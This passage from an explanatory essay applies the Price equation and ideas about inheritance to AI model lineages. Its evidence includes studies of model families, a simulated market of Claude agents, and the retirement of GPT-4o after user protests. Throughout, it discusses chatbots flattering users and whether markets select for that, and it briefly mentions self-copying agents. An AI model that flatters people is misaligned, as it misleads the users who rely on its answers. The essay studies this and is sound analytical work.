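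One of these common changes is a move towards English. Large original models often list many languages, but their descendants tend to list one or a few, usually including English. Laufer and colleagues think this suggests considerable market pressure for English-language products. They found no comparable drift towards Chinese, even though developers were publishing more and more Chinese models. They also acknowledge that such trends may reflect developers' habits.

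Developers' habits when modifying models could explain the drift without any selection among finished models. Developers may fine-tune in English because the available datasets and tests are in English. They also fill in the metadata themselves, so a model that lists only English may still work well in French. Some other trends in the study look more like the result of habit than of demand. Descriptions of modified models are about half as long as those of their parent models, and about 30% contain a phrase indicating that software generated them. Developers also often replace restrictive licences with more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms.

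To show that users were selecting English models, researchers would need to compare siblings. If the English-only siblings attracted more downloads, or more developers built on them, this would be evidence of selection. The drift that Laufer and colleagues measured occurs between parent and child, so in the Price equation it counts as a change in transmission, not a link between a trait and success. Even real market demand could appear as a change in transmission, since a developer who expects English models to be popular may make one deliberately.

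The study therefore shows that model families exist and that their listed traits change in consistent directions. It does not establish that users caused those changes, and it did not measure behaviour such as flattery.

### Borrowing across lineages

Biologists call it vertical transmission when traits pass from parents to offspring, and horizontal transmission when they pass between members of the same generation. AI development involves a lot of both. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lines of descent mix in this way. They also mention oblique transmission, where a trait comes from an older individual that is not a parent. A company that trains its new model on a rival's two-year-old chatbot would be an example.

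One reply comes from bacteria, which often acquire genes from unrelated neighbours. Marri, Hao and Golding (2007), in *The role of laterally transferred genes in adaptive evolution*, studied five related bacteria and estimated that each had acquired between 8 and 14% of its genome in this way, though most transferred genes did not last. In *Darwin's goldmine is still open*, Forterre (2012) argues that gene transfer is simply another source of variation for selection to act on.

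Forterre imagines microbes that grow best at 70°C living alongside species that grow best at 60°C or 80°C. Some of the 70°C microbes happen to acquire useful genes from the cooler-living species, and some from the hotter-living one. If the climate then changes, the microbes whose borrowed genes suit the new temperature survive, so temperature still selects among the variants that borrowing produced.

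Biologists disagree about whether the history of microbes forms a tree. Koonin and Wolf (2012), in *Evolution of microbes and viruses*, say that widespread gene transfer calls for a radical revision of the tree of life. Koonin's 2016 review, *Horizontal gene transfer*, says that transfer dominates microbial evolution in quantity, but that the histories of many genes agree well enough to show a central trend of vertical descent. Gene transfer makes ancestry harder to trace, but it does not prevent selection.

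Suppose a new model learns equally from its predecessor, which flatters in 60% of replies, and from a rival's model, which flatters in 20%. If the new model flatters in 40%, it has inherited only half of the difference between the two from its predecessor, but its rate is the average of its two sources, as expected. The trait is still inherited despite the borrowing, though anyone who knew about only one source would misjudge how strongly it is inherited.

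Borrowing can still weaken selection among companies. If they all train on one another's outputs until every chatbot flatters equally, users who want less flattery have no alternative to choose. The comparison with bacteria also doesn't answer Boudry and Friederich's main point. Companies decide what to copy, often with a good idea of what it will do, whereas microbes do not look for useful genes.

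Models can pass on what they learned in training, while animals generally do not pass on learned skills through their genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects this to make AI evolution faster, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls it Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lamarckian inheritance does not rule out selection. According to Forterre, Darwin accepted that organisms could inherit acquired traits but thought those traits still had to survive selection.

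### Lineage records

In their July 2026 letter, Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact AI agents keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters (small add-ons such as those LoRA produces), model mergers, reward models and deployment settings. They are mainly concerned with agents that can copy and modify themselves. They want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage", and developers to ensure that each variant of an agent can be traced and withdrawn.

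For ordinary chatbots, an investigator could use the same records to check whether two versions shared a reward model, and then compare parents and successors within each group, as in the flattery example. With a record of system prompts, the investigator could also check whether a trait had persisted only because the developer had reused an instruction.

Rana and Singh's list does not include training data, through which traits can pass when developers reuse outputs or distill models. A useful record would also need to include the starting parameters, which model wrote the training data, how the developer filtered it, and whether users' choices had determined what went in. Voluntary records are unlikely to be complete. About a third of the models in Laufer and colleagues' study had no descriptive page, and the researchers could trace only the relationships that developers had declared. A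 company that had trained on a rival's outputs without permission would have a reason not to disclose it.

Complete records would rule out some explanations. If they showed that a flattering version shared no parameters, data or reward with an earlier one, it probably didn't inherit the trait unless the developer deliberately imitated the earlier version. But records could not separate causes that a developer passed on together, as OpenAI may have done with the reward and the reused responses behind GPT-5.5's goblins. Separating those would take two more training runs, one with the old reward but not the reused responses, and one with the responses but not the reward.

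## Whether users keep some versions in service and drop others

Even if every successor fully inherits its predecessor's flattery, selection makes flattery more common only if flattering versions stay in use longer than others or give rise to more new versions. The average amount of flattery can change because developers keep some versions and drop others, or because they alter the versions they keep. The Price equation separates these two effects.

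### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, derived the equation for biological populations and then extended it to evolutionary change of any kind. Soubki and colleagues applied it to the responses within a training step, but it works equally well for whole versions. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + average of w · Δz.

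For AI models, z is a version's score for a trait such as flattery. The version's relative success, w, is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number per version. Δz is its successors' average score minus its own. The covariance measures retention because it is positive if versions with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures changes between a version and its successors, such as the effects of retraining.

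Suppose a developer has a plain version and a flattering one, and retraining makes every successor slightly less flattering than its parent.

| | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery score (z) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Successors | 1 | 3 |
| Relative success (w) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Score of each successor | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The two versions' flattery scores average 0.40. Weighting the scores by relative success gives (0.5 × 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.60) / 2 = 0.50, so retention adds 0.10. Retraining then subtracts 0.05, leaving the average at 0.45, up from 0.40. The developer could truthfully say that every retraining had reduced flattery, even though its models had become more flattering on average.

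Success can also mean having a large share of users. If the two versions start with half the users each and the flattering one's share grows to 70%, the average user's exposure to flattery rises from 0.40 to 0.48, even if neither version is retrained. A version can succeed by one measure and fail by the other, such as when few people still use it but the developer builds the next model on it.

As with training steps, the equation describes a change but does not explain it. The flattering version might have left more successors simply because it was cheaper to run.

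The split between retention and retraining can depend on how one writes the equation. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a form that measures the covariance with the successors' scores instead of the parents'. Both forms give the same split in the example above. But suppose retraining had left the plain version's successor unchanged and lowered the scores of the flattering version's successors by 0.10, so that the average rose by only 0.025. Gardner's form would attribute a rise of 0.10 to retention and a fall of 0.075 to retraining, while the form using successors' scores would attribute a rise of 0.075 to retention and a fall of 0.05 to retraining. An investigator should therefore choose a form before looking at the data.

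### A simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what effects keeping some versions and dropping others can have when nobody retrains the model. Each run began with 20 AI agents that all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

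Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined them 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new one. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

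Claude did the rewording, following an instruction that mentioned neither accuracy nor cost. The agents did not know about the payments, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not deliberately adapt to the market.

Both payment rules were harsh. With fines, an agent that was right 37% of the time would lose 215 units per round on average and go bankrupt in about five rounds. An agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. With token charges, an agent had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer, and the first agents used about three times that many.

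The researchers ran each condition ten times. These are the averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages surviving, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. Since accuracy could not help an agent survive, any consistent change had to come from the rewording, which corresponds to Δz in the Price equation. Accuracy and token use both rose over the ten runs, though neither rose significantly, so Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them.

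Rewording may therefore account for some of the rise to 94% in the market with fines, although final accuracy there was significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The rise in token use was not significantly larger than in the neutral condition, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute it to selection. Rewording is a poor explanation for the fall to 10%, because it seems to have raised accuracy, if it had any effect at all.

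Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market neither penalized accuracy nor rewarded errors. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so the markets did not create it. Claude is better at multiplying large numbers when it writes out the steps, and the prompts that spread in the token market discouraged this. One began, "You are a silent calculator". In Sober's terms, there was selection for short answers, which led to selection of wrong answers because accuracy was correlated with token use.

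The surviving lineages also show how strong the selection was. In eight of the ten token-market runs, where agents were charged for tokens, the entire final population descended from a single founder. The largest lineage made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 47% in the market with fines and 32% in the neutral condition. Some lineages die out by chance, and about 13 of the 20 disappeared in the neutral condition. But the token market replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition, about two per round, so it lost nearly all its lineages because its agents reproduced so unevenly.

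### Who set the payment rule

The experimenters set the payment rule, so supporters of either view can cite the result as evidence. On the first view, the rule determined the result, because the two markets used the same model, problems and method of rewording but ended with accuracy of 94% and 10%. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. Boudry would presumably call this breeding, as he does with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

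This market had no customers. A fixed rule set the payment for every answer, so nobody's tastes or judgements could affect which agents survived. A supporter of the second view could still point out that the result emerged from many separate bankruptcies, without anyone inspecting the agents and deciding to keep the inaccurate ones. The experiment shows that retention can change a trait nobody rewards, but not that users would cause such a change.

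The third view would treat inaccuracy as a by-product of selecting for cheap answers. That would describe a company well if it cut its costs this way without realising how its answers would change. It doesn't fit the experimenters, who chose arithmetic to demonstrate a correlated trait because they already knew that accuracy depends on written working. The same rule could therefore produce models that do arithmetic without written working in both cases, but only the experimenters would have foreseen this.

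Researchers could give users a real role by letting customers choose among the agents and pay for the answers they like, then repeat the experiment with different customers. Customers who checked the sums would probably abandon the silent calculators, while those who couldn't check them might keep the cheapest. The second group is more like people who ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel and can't easily tell whether a flattering answer is wrong.

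The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. They present the experiment as an example of how such evolution can happen and do not estimate how common it is in real markets.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users trying to keep a model in service. It had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company brought the model back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. OpenAI later said that some of these customers preferred GPT-4o's style and had needed more time to move creative work to another model.

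OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, though business customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) tracked posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found that activity peaked around the February retirement, above its level in August. OpenAI did not bring the model back this time, so the volume of protest cannot by itself explain why it returned in August and not in February.

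ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good* reports that some users objected to OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily usage for GPT-4o, saying it was low because GPT-5.2 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall. They had a point, because if one user in twenty had a paid subscription, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select GPT-4o. A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week.

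Users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it, either. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of the user's choice. GPT-4o's admirers probably valued it most in those conversations, so some may have stopped selecting it because of the switching. Even so, 2% of eligible users would be a small minority, and the figure is not evidence that most people wanted the old model back.

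OpenAI may also have disliked the trait that some users wanted to keep. Wu notes that OpenAI presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. If this contributed to GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI was selecting against a trait that the model's remaining users favoured. But OpenAI retired five other models on the same day, including both main versions of GPT-5, which many users had found cold. It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, about four months after release, even though feedback about GPT-4o had helped shape GPT-5.1's personality. Models with quite different personalities left ChatGPT within a month of one another, which suggests that age mattered more than warmth.

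GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets developers use a model in their own software. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that OpenAI would withdraw the original May 2024 version on 23 October, along with sixteen other models and the versions that customers had fine-tuned from them. Retiring a model can therefore also remove the models derived from it. The remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

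The API never offered a permanent copy of the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users last used. According to Wu, the newest fixed version dates from November 2024, and OpenAI removed the continually updated one in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a supporter's proposal in October that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models but keep the training data and methods private. This would let users keep and copy GPT-4o whatever OpenAI decided.

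### What the protesters wanted to keep

The protest is evidence that some users wanted to keep a version, but they may have had reasons unrelated to its traits. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Only 31 posts described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", but these were more than three times as likely as other posts to appeal to users' rights.

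Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two categories.

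Of the reasons users might want to keep a model, liking its style is the most directly connected to a trait. Someone who objects to losing a choice might defend a blunt model just as strongly, and someone who has talked to one model for a year may miss the shared history more than the style. Even someone who prefers GPT-4o's warmth may not want flattery.

The protesters are also an unusual sample, because people who were happy with the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. The posts don't establish how the models differed, either. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy, and its authors knew of no published study that had measured this. Without such measurements for each version, an investigator has no values of z to put into the Price equation.

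### How long users stay with a model

Ordinary usage records include people who never protest. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses records from OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models through a single interface. The paper is mainly about share prices, but it also reports how long accounts kept using a model.

About 5% of the accounts that started using a model were still active on it in the twelfth week. Accounts were more likely to stay with the company that made the model. Among five leading developers, between 6% (Meta) and 13% (Anthropic) of new accounts were using one of the company's models in the twelfth week. On average, 35% of the top ten models by tokens were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85% of the top ten companies.

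Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution that satisfied customers help pay for the next generation of a model. These figures suggest that their money supports a company more reliably than it supports any particular version. A company can change a model's personality and keep many of its customers, which weakens selection on personality.

Some groups of users are much more loyal. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Most later groups left sooner. The study's figures will tend to be higher than those of Borri and colleagues because it measured activity by month, while they looked at a single week. *State of AI* suggests that the loyal users had found the first model able to do a difficult job, then built their software and routines around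 it. If so, they stayed because of the model's abilities and the trouble of switching, and flattery need not have played a part.

OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and Borri and colleagues say it probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. Flattery may matter little to a programmer comparing models through an API, but it might keep someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening from leaving. OpenAI could examine this with its own records of which versions people used and when they left.

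### Trials, adoption and retirement

The question of whether users kept a version covers three decisions, and users make only one of them.

| Decision | Who decides | How users affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate passes a trial | The developer | A small share of users try the candidate, and the developer studies their reactions |
| Which version people adopt | Users, or the organisation that manages their accounts | They choose among the versions on offer, but the developer sets the default and the price |
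| Which version leaves service | The developer | Low usage may hasten a retirement, and complaints may delay or reverse it |

Users' reactions in a trial can strongly influence whether a developer releases a model, as they did when OpenAI approved the April 2025 update. But the developer makes the decision and can reject a candidate that trial users like. Those users may also like a candidate for a few days without wanting to use it for a year.

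Many people adopt a new version by doing nothing. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, existing conversations moved to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and educational customers have somewhat more choice. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that their workspaces switch to the newest models automatically, but that organisations can turn on some older ones for a limited period. A new version's growing share of users is therefore weak evidence that people prefer it. The number of people who switched back while they still could would be more informative.

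The developer decides whether to retire a model, even when that decision closely follows usage. OpenAI did not promise to keep whichever version attracted the most users, which would effectively have let its customers decide whether to keep GPT-4o. It could weigh their choices against its costs, its concerns about emotional reliance and its plans for newer models.

### Price, capability, habit and small numbers

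Even when users choose freely, a version that flatters them may be popular for another reason, such as its capability. ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, according to an estimate Wu cites. New subscribers can hardly have been paying for a personality they had not yet seen.

The effect of price on usage is hard to measure. *State of AI* found that a model costing 10% less had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which would hide some of the effect. When Borri and colleagues adjusted for differences between models, a 1% lower price went with about 1.2% more usage. The relationship disappeared when they compared companies offering the same model on the same day. An investigator who adjusted for price using only one of these estimates could overestimate or underestimate the influence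 of flattery.

Habit can keep an old version in use after better ones appear. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that people use old and new versions of open models at the same time, and suggests that their existing software influences which version they choose. In the latest month of the OpenRouter data, only 36% of applications used more than one model. If flattering versions are older, habit could make flattery look more popular than it is.

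There are also very few versions to compare. Suppose a company has three flattering models and three plain ones, and retires three of the six at random. The chance that it keeps exactly the three flattering ones is one in twenty, so even a perfect match between flattery and survival would be only borderline evidence. ChatGPT's history also can't be rerun. Even after running their neutral market ten times, with 20 agents in each run, Pilgrim and colleagues could not tell whether a rise in accuracy from 38% to 67% was due to chance.

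Companies usually retire their oldest models first, which makes the comparison even harder. If each new version flatters less than the last, companies will retire the more flattering versions sooner, even if every user loves them. The covariance between flattery and survival in the Price equation would then be negative, but users would not have caused it.

A developer could avoid most of these problems with a longer trial. It would train two versions as similar as possible except in how much they flattered, charge the same for both, and randomly assign each user one as the default. Users could switch at any time. If, after several months, more people had switched to the flattering version than away from it, price, age and habit would be unlikely explanations. For this preference to shape later models, the developer would still have to build its next version on the one users had kept.
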